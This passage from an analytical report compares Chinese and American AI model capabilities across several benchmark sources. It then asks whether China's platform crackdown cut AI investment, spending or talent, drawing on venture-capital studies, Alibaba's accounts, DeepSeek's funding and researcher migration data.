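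| Source | Chinese model | Yardstick | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | best available each day, 2023 to 2025 | index of many tests | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| Stanford HAI | Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, March 2026 | Arena votes | 39 points, or 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | nine tests in five fields | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | simulated attacks on networks | 4 to 5 months |
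| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 64 days, or 93 by 3 December |

Raschka measured the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score to the day a developer published the weights of a model that matched it. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Counted to 3 December, the lag was 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open model. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro since 23 October, 12 days before it released the weights (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Counted to that date, the lag was 52 days.

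Epoch AI averages the lag over every day, including the long waits between Chinese releases, so its figure will usually exceed one calculated on the day of a launch. A single launch can also change the lag a great deal. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web tracker that uses an Artificial Analysis index, puts DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, 9.8 months behind. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, released less than four weeks later, 130 days (about 4.3 months) behind. The two used different versions of the index, but the lag clearly fell by about half within a month.

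**Public and private tests.** Many benchmark questions are public, so developers can tune models to them or accidentally include them in training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the result largely applies to them. The same tracker that gives DeepSeek V3's lag puts DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, while CAISI puts it eight months behind.

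In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests. It trailed by much more on PortBench, an unpublished test of converting software from one programming language to another, where it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78, and on a partly private set of abstract puzzles, where it scored 46 per cent to 79. Across all the tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's.

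CAISI is an American government agency, so it might be biased toward finding an American lead. It guarded against this by fixing its list of tests before it saw the results, and the independent comparison of public and private benchmarks supports its finding. The private tests therefore seem to deserve more weight, and an estimated lag of two months for DeepSeek V4 Pro looks too short.

Chinese models do best on questions with short answers and worst on long tasks they must complete on their own. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model yet. It nearly matched GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge (89.3 to 89.8), but was far behind on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises (40.0 to 73.5).

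Its successor, Kimi K3, divided opinion for the same reason. In July 2026, Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks". Three days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The agencies also asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The leading models gained the ability to run their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, but Kimi K3 never did. The agencies did not estimate the gap in months, and they tested only hacking, with the American models' safeguards switched off to measure their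 maximum capability.

UK AISI's broader estimate also had the gap closing, with the best open-weight models four to seven months behind on hacking in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro then performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, although neither model completed the hardest exercise.

The 39-point gap between the American and Chinese models on Arena implies that users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7 per cent for this gap means little, because the Arena scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the percentage by more than a third without changing any predicted vote.

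The top American score rose from 1,405 points in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that rate, the 39-point difference is roughly five months, which is close to the other estimates. In February 2025, just after R1 appeared, the difference was only 5 points, or less than a month. But voters reward style as well as accuracy, and Stanford HAI cites research suggesting that developers can improve their Arena rankings by adapting to the site.

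Small changes in scores can greatly change the measured lag, because Epoch AI counts two models as equal if their scores lie within one point. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025, the lag stood at about seven and a half months, because on that winter's scores no Chinese model had yet matched OpenAI's o3, released that April. By May 2026 Epoch AI had rescored both models, with DeepSeek-V3.2 at 146.5 and o3 at 147.3. Under the same one-point rule, DeepSeek-V3.2 now matches o3 and also xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. This reduces the lag on its launch day to just under four months, although neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI had changed its model.

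In a newer analysis that handles the uncertainty differently, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, or six months if an open model must score higher than a closed one to count as having caught up. Epoch AI moved its index to a new statistical model in November 2026, as listed in *Our latest work*, so its older and newer lag estimates may not be strictly comparable.

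Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because the best Chinese model is sometimes closed. In March 2026 it was Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, which had 10 more Arena points than the best open-weight model, GLM-5. If a closed Chinese model was ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, China's true lag was shorter than three months. A bias that makes the lag look too short is probably larger. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that American labs may have unreleased models, which no public index can score.

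A reasonable estimate of the gap in spring 2026 is four to eight months, with the top of that range more likely for difficult work that a model must do unaided. Kimi K3.1 Pro has probably narrowed the gap since.

### How much the crackdown could have cost

The Chinese lag peaked in May 2024, two years after the Politburo called for an end to the rectification campaign. The crackdown could have had a delayed effect, because models released in 2024 depended on people and funds that labs had gathered over the previous few years. But GPT-4 was such a large advance that it would have put OpenAI far ahead of any follower even without a crackdown. Google also lagged at first, which suggests that GPT-4 explains much of the Chinese lag.

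Alibaba, the firm that regulators punished most heavily, was among the labs that closed the gap, which is evidence against lasting damage from the crackdown. Stanford HAI's chart of the leading Chinese models since 2023 labels six: two from Alibaba, two from Zhipu (a company that grew out of Tsinghua University), and one each from DeepSeek and ByteDance. By March 2026 Alibaba's best model had 1,449 Arena points, compared with 1,416 for Mistral, a leading European lab, and 1,335 for Meta. Both are well-funded Western companies that had faced nothing comparable to Alibaba's punishment.

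Assuming that China would not have overtaken the United States even without the campaign, the campaign's lasting setback to China's best model can't be larger than the entire present lag, which is between two and eight months. A shortage of compute must account for part of that lag. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in a single year as Zhipu and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, combined. By the same reasoning, the temporary setback in May 2024 could have been up to 14 months, minus whatever part of the gap came from OpenAI's lead over everyone.

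The campaign could have slowed Chinese AI by more if Chinese labs would otherwise have led the world by now. But Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Yuan 1.0 shows that Chinese developers reached GPT-3's scale only as their Western rivals moved past it. To have taken the lead, Chinese labs would have had to progress much faster than anything on record.

A short lag could also hide damage to Chinese labs' ability to make their own discoveries. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of "distilling" Anthropic's models, which means training on their outputs. A lab that learns this way can stay a few months behind the leader even if its own research is weak, but it would struggle to get ahead. If the allegation is true and the practice is common, the lag measures how quickly Chinese labs can follow,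 and it would barely grow if a crackdown had taken away their ability to lead.

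## Did the crackdown cut investment in AI?

The crackdown probably reduced venture investment in the industries closest to the big platforms, such as online shopping, games and logistics. It is harder to show that the crackdown reduced investment in AI. Alibaba's spending on buildings and equipment fell by 40 per cent just as large language models took off, but the company had plenty of cash at the time. DeepSeek's money and first chips came from a hedge fund, which needed neither venture investors nor the platforms.

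### Venture capital near the platforms

In *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* (2025), Rong, Sokol and colleagues compared Chinese venture investment before and after the Platform Guidelines of February 2021. In 41 of the 168 industries they studied, one of six companies (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan and the retailer JD.com) already had a core business, a subsidiary or a stake in a large start-up or listed firm. The other 127 had no such tie. After the guidelines, monthly investments in the 41 exposed industries fell by 22.66 per cent relative to the others, and the number of new firms fell by 17.37 per cent. Most of the decline was in early-stage funding.

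These figures come from a difference-in-differences calculation, and the raw averages in an earlier draft of the paper, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition*, show how it works. The draft covers the twelve months before the guidelines and the twelve months after, and it counts each investor in a deal as a separate investment, so a deal with three investors counts three times.

| Monthly average per industry | Before | After | Change |
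|---|---|---|---|
| Investments, exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 | −0.35 |
| Investments, other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 | +1.34 |
| New firms, exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 | −3.01 |
| New firms, other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 | −1.91 |

Investments in the exposed industries fell by 0.35 a month, a drop too small to distinguish from chance, while investments in the other industries rose by 1.34 a month. The measured effect is the difference, −1.69 investments a month, and most of it comes from growth in the other industries. The number of new firms fell by 3.01 in the exposed industries and by 1.91 in the others, a difference of −1.10.

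For their main estimate the researchers used a regression, which in simplified form is

ln(1 + y) = β × (exposed × after) + industry effect + month effect + error

where y is the number of investments or new firms in one industry in one month. The industry effect absorbs lasting differences between, say, dating apps and farming. The month effect absorbs anything that hits every industry at once, such as a lockdown. What remains for β is the extra change in exposed industries after the guidelines. In the draft β was −0.267 for investments and −0.187 for new firms, which the draft presented as falls of 26.73 and 18.72 per cent. Because the outcome is a logarithm, the percentage change is really e^β − 1, or falls of 23.5 and 17.1 per cent, which are close to the published figures.

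The estimated size of the fall in investment depends on the method, though no version showed a rise. The fall shrank to about 17 per cent when the researchers counted each deal once, however many investors joined it, and grew to about 34 per cent when they used a model designed for raw counts.

The calculation is valid only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the crackdown. Nobody can observe that, but the researchers found no sign that the groups were diverging beforehand. To check whether chance could explain the result, they picked 41 industries at random, treated them as the exposed ones, and estimated the effect, repeating this 500 times. The average false effect was about zero, and the real one was 3.6 standard deviations from that average.

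That check can't rule out another event that affected internet businesses in particular, such as the pandemic. The "before" year ran from February 2020 to January 2021, when lockdowns were pushing customers online, and investors might have lost interest in online businesses in 2021 even without the crackdown. The researchers' best evidence against this explanation is a comparison of the exposed industries with the 41 others whose companies had the most similar descriptions. The effect on investment was just as large, so the pandemic is probably not the main explanation.

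Regulators halted Ant's listing in November 2020 and opened the Alibaba investigation that December, but monthly estimates show no measurable fall in investment in the exposed industries until February, when the guidelines took effect. Venture investors seem to have reacted only once the rules covered a whole class of business, not when regulators acted against one famous company. The monthly estimates are noisy, however, and an earlier fall of about 10 per cent could have gone undetected.

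### What the venture figures leave out

The 41 exposed industries are mostly consumer businesses, with a few in payments, advertising and logistics software, and none is AI. The main sample also omits 16 industries that the state supported under its "Made in China 2025" plan, which covers robots and new information technology. Adding them back made the fall in investment slightly smaller. If those 16 industries had received the money that left the platforms' industries, the gap between exposed and unexposed industries should have grown.

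Counting investments is also a poor way to measure funding for frontier AI, where one very large investment matters more than a hundred small ones. The sample ends in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release. By design, it also excludes investments by the six platforms, which were cutting back too. In December 2021 Tencent cut its stake in JD.com from 17 per cent to 2.3 per cent, and in January 2022 ByteDance disbanded its strategic investment department. The estimate therefore leaves out some of the funding that start-ups lost from backers who understood the technology.

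Investors who avoided the exposed industries may have put their money somewhere more useful for AI. In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, a summary of their research, Rong and colleagues say the fall in investment does not appear to come from investors simply moving capital abroad. They think investors grew more cautious because they no longer knew which business models regulators would accept. This does not establish how much money moved between industries inside China.

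The draft's averages show investments across all 168 industries rising by a quarter, from about 628 a month to about 784, which fits Creemers's point that Chinese technology investment reached a record in 2021. If no money moved between industries, the exposed ones lost 1.69 investments a month each, or about 69 a month in total. If every lost investment went to one of the other industries instead, about 52 a month moved and the country lost none. The second number is smaller because the comparison counts each moved investment twice, once as a loss to the exposed industries and once as a gain to the others. The true national loss is presumably somewhere between zero and 69 a month, but the study can't determine where.

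New start-ups in the exposed industries also became less likely to resemble the big platforms' businesses. Some founders may have moved into AI, but the study didn't track them.

### An ordinary law had a similar effect

The crackdown's effect looks less exceptional when compared with the effect of an ordinary law. China passed its Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, and it took effect in June 2017. Liu, Sengstschmid and Dou (2024), in *The Short-Run Effects of the Cybersecurity Law on Venture Capital Investment*, compared venture deals in China with deals in nearly 70 other countries between November 2015 and June 2018. In the internet and software industries, Chinese deals fell by about 9 per cent after the law passed and by about 18 per cent after it took effect. Deals in other Chinese industries rose by about a fifth.

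Foreign investors pulled back most. After the law took effect, deals by foreign investors alone fell by about a third, and joint deals between foreign and Chinese investors fell by nearly half. Deals by Chinese investors alone did not fall significantly. The sizes of the two declines are converted from logarithmic estimates.

Liu and colleagues also ran a stricter test, comparing China with an artificial group built by weighting the other countries and the earlier months to track China as closely as possible. By that measure, internet and software deals fell more, by about 30 per cent. But Chinese investors also cut back, and there was no significant rise in other industries. The apparent shift of money into other sectors is therefore much less certain than the fall itself. Some of the fall may also have had other causes, because Liu and colleagues date the start of a general slump in Chinese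 venture deals to March 2016, eight months before the law passed.

The two studies differ partly because they answer different questions. Rong and colleagues compared industries within China, so their result would miss a drop in investment that affected every Chinese industry equally. Liu and colleagues compared China with other countries, so their result would include a national drop but also the effects of anything else that happened only in China. The studies' findings on foreign money are compatible, because a foreign fund that stops buying into Chinese start-ups is different from a Chinese fund that takes its capital overseas.

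The estimates for the two episodes overlap, at 17 to 34 per cent for the platform campaign and roughly 10 to 30 per cent for the Cybersecurity Law. If a routine law with months of warning did about as much harm as a sudden campaign, then any strict new rules for internet companies may have caused part of the harm that the crackdown did in 2021.

The older law is also more relevant to AI, because machine learning was among the most common specialities of the internet and software start-ups in the sample. Yet Chinese start-ups led the world in AI funding in 2017, the year the law came into force. Investors can make fewer deals in the internet sector while putting far more money into the part that excites them most.

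### What Alibaba spent

Most of China's large models from 2020 to 2022 came from established companies and research institutes, which did not depend on venture capital. Alibaba paid the largest fine, so its budget is a good place to look for damage. The figures below show its capital spending, which covers warehouses, offices and land as well as data centres, for financial years ending on 31 March. The yuan figures for 2024 to 2026 come from Alibaba's annual report, the earlier ones from Stocknear's *Alibaba Cash Flow Statement*, and the dollar figures from TickerLeague, another financial data site.

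| Year to 31 March | Billion yuan | Billion dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | 6.7 |
| 2021 | 43.2 | 6.4 |
| 2022 | 53.3 | 8.3 |
| 2023 | 34.4 | 5.0 |
| 2024 | 32.1 | 4.6 |
| 2025 | 86.0 | 11.9 |
| 2026 | 126.1 | 18.3 |

Alibaba's spending fell by 36 per cent in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by March 2024 it was 40 per cent below its peak. If the company had kept spending at its 2022 level, it would have invested about 40 billion yuan more over the two years to March 2024.

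Alibaba's spending, though, rose by 23 per cent during the harshest year of the campaign, the twelve months that began nine days before the fine. It fell the following year, while Beijing was easing off. The crackdown may have had a delayed effect, since companies plan data centres well ahead. But the year of the cut also brought the Shanghai lockdown, a weak economy and the American chip controls, any of which could have discouraged large orders for servers.

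Alibaba did not cut its capital spending for lack of cash. Its operations brought in 143 billion yuan in the year to March 2022 and 200 billion the year after, while its capital spending fell from 37 per cent of that cash to 17 per cent. In the year to March 2025 it spent 87 billion yuan buying back its own shares, slightly more than it spent on buildings and equipment. The crackdown may have contributed to that choice, since it had helped to push the share price down and managers may have seen little reward for expanding. That motive is plausible, but the accounts cannot confirm it.

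Weak demand for AI computing is at least as good an explanation as the crackdown. In a May 2023 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that large companies rarely build computing clusters purely for research and instead wait until customers need them (Yu 2023, *The Madness of High-Flyer*). He said Chinese cloud companies built the systems for large-scale training only in 2022, when makers of self-driving cars wanted to rent them. If he was right, Alibaba missed the start of the boom for the same reason as many companies with no regulatory trouble.

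Research spending shows no obvious collapse, although the evidence is thinner. Alibaba spent 57.2 billion yuan on product development in the year to March 2025 (5.7 per cent of revenue) and 66.5 billion the next year (6.5 per cent). For the crackdown years, the NDRC's total for the ten largest platforms combines three years, so it could hide a dip in any one year.

Alibaba's capital spending nearly tripled in the year to March 2025, so whatever had held it back did not last. Most of that year had passed before Xi received Jack Ma in Beijing. In the year to March 2026, Alibaba spent 50 billion yuan more on buildings and equipment than its operations earned, which it probably would not have done if it still feared another round of punishment.

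### Money from the state

State funds were large enough that they could have replaced some of the lost private money. Isabelle Zhang reports in *The Hidden Trade-off in Public Venture Capital* that Chinese government venture funds had committed more than $400 billion by 2022, about two-thirds the size of the American venture market. City governments run most of these funds. A typical one invests in other funds, requires private investors to invest alongside it, and must back both local companies and industries the state favours.

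Zhang studied 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, using a form of difference-in-differences to compare those that had set up such a fund with those that had not. Early-stage venture investment rose after a city adopted a fund. Rong and colleagues found this kind of investment disappearing from the platforms' industries, so the state could replace it, at least in volume.

The number of new firms nevertheless fell in those cities, because it rose less in the industries that the state supported than it fell in the rest. Zhang's 22 interviews with investors, advisers and lawyers suggest that this happened because fund managers are exempt from liability when an investment in an approved industry fails, but are more exposed if they back anything else. Private investors then follow the state's choices because doing so helps them attract later funding, win approvals and list companies on the stock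 market. China could therefore move private money into favoured technologies without punishing anyone.

Zhang also found that cities with government funds produced fewer invention patents, which examiners check for novelty, and more design patents, which they don't. Patents are an imperfect measure of research, especially in software, but the result suggests that city government money produced less innovation per yuan than private investment. Zhang's examples of industries the state favours are semiconductors, new energy and advanced materials. Money for chips could help AI in the long run, but it would not have paid for training a language model in 2022.

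Governments can also support AI firms by buying from them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that firms with these contracts then developed more software for commercial customers too. This helps explain China's strength in facial recognition. It is less relevant to language models, which police forces had little reason to buy before ChatGPT.

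The state funded some large models directly through the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, but the first Chinese lab to reach the frontier after ChatGPT owed little to such support.

### The hedge fund behind DeepSeek

DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund in Hangzhou that uses mathematical models to trade shares. Liang and two university classmates began trading in 2008 and set up the firm in 2015. It tried machine learning in 2016 and was using it in its investment products by 2018.

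High-Flyer bought its chips in stages, according to Yu. It had about 100 graphics processors in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019, the year it founded an AI company. Its first supercomputer, Fire-Flyer 1, had 1,100 of them and cost about 200 million yuan. In 2021 it built Fire-Flyer 2 for 1 billion yuan, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By 2023 no more than five Chinese companies had that many advanced chips.

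The design of Fire-Flyer 2 suggests that the cluster was not built for large language models, though its designers allowed for them. DeepSeek's engineers explain in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) that they chose a cheaper version of the A100 because most AI models in 2021 were small enough to run well on it. Each server delivered about 83 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's standard machine for 60 per cent of the price, and simpler networking helped cut the cost of the whole cluster by about half. The engineers also left room for a faster connection between the chips, which they added when large language models arrived.

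High-Flyer's troubles began later that year. In September 2021 it managed about 90 billion yuan and was China's largest quantitative fund. Bloomberg reported that one of its main funds then lost 13 per cent in three months, while the market index it followed lost 1 per cent. In November the firm stopped accepting new money, and in December it apologised to investors for the largest losses in its history. It blamed its AI for mistiming trades and the industry for growing so fast that everyone was making similar bets. Regulators had meanwhile slowed approvals of new quantitative funds and were watching their trading more closely.

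*How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China’s narrative* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues) describes High-Flyer as under "mounting regulatory pressure" in 2022. On 28 January that year the firm publicly denied that quantitative funds had caused a fall in Chinese share prices, and in March its head of marketing advised clients who disliked volatility to withdraw their money. By early 2025 the firm's assets had dropped to about 60 billion yuan according to TechCentral, or to a little over 20 billion according to an employee quoted by Yicai Global (2025).

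Some accounts conclude that regulation drove these funds into AI. GMT Eight's *From Trading Floors to Tech Labs* (2025) lists tighter rules on algorithmic trading among the causes, along with falling returns. If that were true of High-Flyer, DeepSeek would be an unintended benefit of state pressure.

The order of events is evidence against the idea that High-Flyer moved into AI to escape regulators. It founded its AI company and bought its first thousand chips two years before its troubles began. It committed a billion yuan to Fire-Flyer 2 in 2021, when it was near its peak and its assets grew for most of the year. Liang said that a purely quantitative investor would have needed only a few chips, and that he bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do. He also said that OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 had shown that progress would take a lot of compute. A founder might prefer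 that explanation to one about escaping regulators, but the purchases support it.

ChatGPT also explains DeepSeek's timing better than regulation does. Liang began hiring for the new team at the end of 2022, when ChatGPT had just become popular, and High-Flyer named the company in May 2023. Chinese authorities promised tougher rules for quantitative funds after a market rout in February 2024 (Fortune, *‘Markets are brutal’*, 2024), but by then DeepSeek was nine months old and had released its first language model. Caixin's Liu Ran writes in *What Is the DeepSeek Effect?* (2025) that quantitative funds had only narrowly escaped strict regulation.

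A weaker version of the claim may still be right. High-Flyer could spare engineers and computers more easily once its trading business stopped growing, and it did lend staff to DeepSeek at the start. But the shrinking business also earned less in fees, which paid for DeepSeek's research. It is not obvious which effect was larger.

The crackdown may also have helped investment in AI. Quantitative funds took in large sums in 2021, and their assets grew by 60 per cent in the first nine months. Some of that money may have come from investors leaving the technology and property shares that regulators had just targeted. If so, the campaign against the platforms helped to pay for Fire-Flyer 2. This is speculation, but it fits the dates, unlike the idea that pressure on High-Flyer came first.

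The early stages of frontier AI required little money. Fire-Flyer 2 cost less than 2 per cent of Alibaba's capital spending for the year to March 2022, and Alibaba's fine alone would have paid for 18 such clusters. Chinese technology companies could easily afford to prepare for large language models in 2021, despite the crackdown. The crackdown could at most have made them less willing to take the risk.

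Venture capital did not help DeepSeek. Liang said that many venture investors were wary of funding research because they needed to sell their stakes and wanted products quickly. Caixin's *How China's Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) reports that Chinese venture investors tended to avoid risky AI projects and that several other quantitative funds also began training models. Tighter control over foreign listings may have made investors more impatient by making their stakes harder to sell. But investors everywhere want to sell eventually, and a lab that intended to publish its results and put off making money would have struggled to attract them in any year.

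### The gap with the United States

According to Stanford's *AI Index*, private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion into AI in China, a ratio of 23 to one. The measured effects of the crackdown are far too small to explain this gap. If the campaign had permanently reduced Chinese AI investment by a third, about the largest estimate that Rong and colleagues obtained for the platforms' own industries, the Chinese total without it would have been about $19 billion and the ratio 15 to one. To account for the entire gap, the crackdown would have had to eliminate 96 per cent of Chinese investment. The number of venture deals is an imperfect guide here, since a few very large funding rounds could have vanished without changing it much.

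Much of the gap comes from what the total counts. It covers money that companies raise from private investors, so it leaves out most of what large companies spend from their own earnings. Alibaba's capital spending in the year to March 2026 was $18.3 billion, more than the whole Chinese figure, although not all of it was for AI. The total also leaves out High-Flyer's support for DeepSeek and much of what government funds and state institutes provide. Counting everything would probably make the gap look smaller but would not close it, because American companies also spend heavily from their own earnings.

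The rest has several causes largely unrelated to the campaign of 2020 to 2022. American labs were raising money on a scale that no other country matched. The US government now limits American investment in Chinese AI, which excludes some of the investors who once financed Chinese start-ups. Export controls also make additional money less useful to Chinese labs, since they can't freely buy the best chips.

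The ratio is a poor guide to capability in any case, since Chinese labs trailed by only months in 2026 with a small fraction of the private investment.

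## Did skilled people leave?

Few of China's top AI researchers seem to have left the country during the crackdown. Internet companies laid off many people, but the reported cuts were mainly in delivery, retail and tutoring. At least three of the labs that later narrowed the gap with the United States had founders from outside the platform companies.

"Talent flight" can mean founders taking their fortunes abroad, engineers emigrating, or engineers leaving platform companies for other Chinese employers. The last of these might have helped China's AI, so a single figure for talent lost would be misleading.

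### Founders

The best-known founders gave up power but stayed rich, and stepping back from a company is not the same as emigrating. Colin Huang, who had stepped back from Pinduoduo, briefly became China's richest person in 2024, according to Bloomberg, and the heads of Tencent and Xiaomi publicly backed Beijing's new line.

If an owner did emigrate, Chinese AI would mainly lose a backer willing to take a large risk. One such person can matter, as Liang Wenfeng did by funding DeepSeek through his hedge fund. The usual talent surveys would miss this loss because they track people who write research papers.

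### Layoffs at the platforms

The largest single cut was in tutoring, where New Oriental's founder confirmed that the company had dismissed 60,000 workers (TechNode, *Chinese tech giants are still slashing headcounts*, 2022). Probably few of them were machine-learning engineers.

In online shopping and delivery, TechNode's *China's tech layoffs* (2022) counted at least 11 major companies that cut staff between July 2021 and March 2022. Alibaba dismissed 30 per cent of its local services staff, and in April Meituan began cutting up to 20 per cent across its business lines. BusinessLIVE's *Alibaba and Tencent 'prepare for winter' with first major layoffs likely* (2022) quoted a person familiar with Alibaba's plans who thought the company might cut more than 15 per cent of its workforce, about 39,000 people.

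The CAC disputed this. Caixin's *Chinese internet companies add 79,100 jobs in nine months* (2022) reports that the agency counted 295,900 new hires and 216,800 departures at a dozen internet companies between July 2021 and mid-March 2022, a net gain of 79,100 jobs. The state newspaper Global Times reported that 11 of the 12 companies had hired more people than they lost. Light Reading, a telecoms trade publication, called the CAC's statement a "ham-fisted attempt to explain away heavy job cuts".

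Scepticism about the CAC's count was reasonable because the CAC had run part of the campaign, but even an accurate count could mislead. The count began in July, when many new graduates start work, and ended before Meituan's April cuts. A company can also dismiss experienced staff while hiring cheaper graduates. Caixin's *Charts of the Day* (2023), using annual reports, found that six of China's ten biggest technology companies reduced their workforces by about 4 to 10 per cent in 2022. Alibaba was one of the six, so its cut that year was well below the 15 per cent the insider had predicted.

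Caixin attributed the reductions to both the slowing economy and the clampdown, and the two causes are hard to separate in individual cases. In *From Apps to Dumplings*, Osawa described an advertising worker who joined Tencent in early 2022 despite the crackdown and lost the job in May, after a lockdown had crippled Shanghai.

Layoff totals don't distinguish AI researchers from other employees, so Alibaba's publications are better evidence about its AI teams. Those teams kept releasing large models after the fine, although a team can keep publishing for a while after its best people leave.

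### Where top researchers work

The best survey of elite researchers shows that their number in China grew during the crackdown. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), MacroPolo, a project of the American think tank the Paulson Institute, studied researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. It used the country of each researcher's first degree as a proxy for origin. The 2019 sample had 675 researchers from 175 randomly chosen papers, and the institute repeated the survey for 2022.

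| Share of all top researchers (per cent) | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29 | 47 |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11 | 28 |
| Working at US institutions | 59 | 42 |
| First degree from China, working at US institutions | 16 | 16 |

The last row is a calculation. In 2019, 27 per cent of the researchers at US institutions had Chinese first degrees, and 27 per cent of 59 is 16. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* cites the same institute's figure of 38 per cent for 2022, and 38 per cent of 42 is also 16. The share of top researchers who came from China grew by 18 points in three years, and the share working at Chinese institutions grew by 17, so almost all the growth took place inside China.

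ChatGPT can't have caused this change, because NeurIPS had accepted the 2022 papers before OpenAI released it. The change also doesn't resemble the departure of technology workers from Russia after 2022. But the crackdown may still have done harm, because even more researchers might have stayed in China without it.

Top researchers worldwide also became less likely to work abroad. Nearly all of India's top researchers worked abroad in 2019, but by 2022 a fifth worked in India. Across all countries, the share of top researchers working outside their own country fell from 55 to 42 per cent. Pandemic travel restrictions probably account for some of this, and they would have kept Chinese researchers at home regardless of Beijing's actions against Alibaba.

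American policy was another reason to stay in China. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes student visa restrictions from 2018 onward, long delays in renewals, and prosecutions of Chinese researchers that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

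Sheehan and Zhuang also traced the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were at US institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. An older Georgetown University study had a similar result, according to The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*. It found that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years.

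The two groups are not quite alike, and with only 100 people the margin of error is about seven points either way. Within those limits, the share who returned home barely changed. If the crackdown frightened researchers who were abroad, more of them should have stayed in the United States, while hostile visa policy should have sent more of them home. Neither may have had much effect, or they may have cancelled each other out, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

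### What the 89 per cent figure counts

The most widely quoted statistic on AI migration provides almost no information about China. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had dropped 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year alone. The full chapter shows that these figures measure net flow, or arrivals minus departures, which can fall by 89 per cent without any drop in arrivals if enough people leave.

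The numbers come from Zeki, a data company that tracks 658,000 people who have contributed to AI research, data sets or new models. Stanford HAI's appendix lists the 21 countries covered, and China is not among them, so the data do not show how many researchers China gained or lost.

On this measure, the American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. Each country's 2025 value is a multiple of one twelfth, as it would be if monthly head counts were averaged over a year. So 26.0 probably means a net gain of 26 people a month, or about 310 a year. The data set includes 220,520 people in the United States.

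If 26 is 89 per cent below the 2017 level, the 2017 level was about 236. The net flow into the United States therefore rose during the years of China's crackdown, and the whole decline came after 2022. If 26 is 80 per cent below the 2024 level, the 2024 level was about 130, so roughly half of the decline since 2017 came in the last year. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) misreports the 80 per cent as the last year's share of the total decline.

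The 2025 figure may also change, because Zeki assumes that people who have not updated their professional profiles are still in their last known location. This hides recent moves in both directions.

### Who built the new labs

If the crackdown had freed people to join AI start-ups, former platform employees would probably be among the founders of the leading labs. But DeepSeek's Liang came from finance, and Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, where he was the lead author of widely cited papers. He founded Moonshot in 2023 and is one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China.

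Three labs are a small sample, and their later recruits may have included many people from Alibaba or Baidu. People were also moving to established employers. Of the other nine returnees, five became professors at leading Chinese universities and two took leadership roles at technology giants.

DeepSeek's workforce has received the closest study. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a public database of research publications. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had been affiliated with an American institution, 31 of them for only one year.

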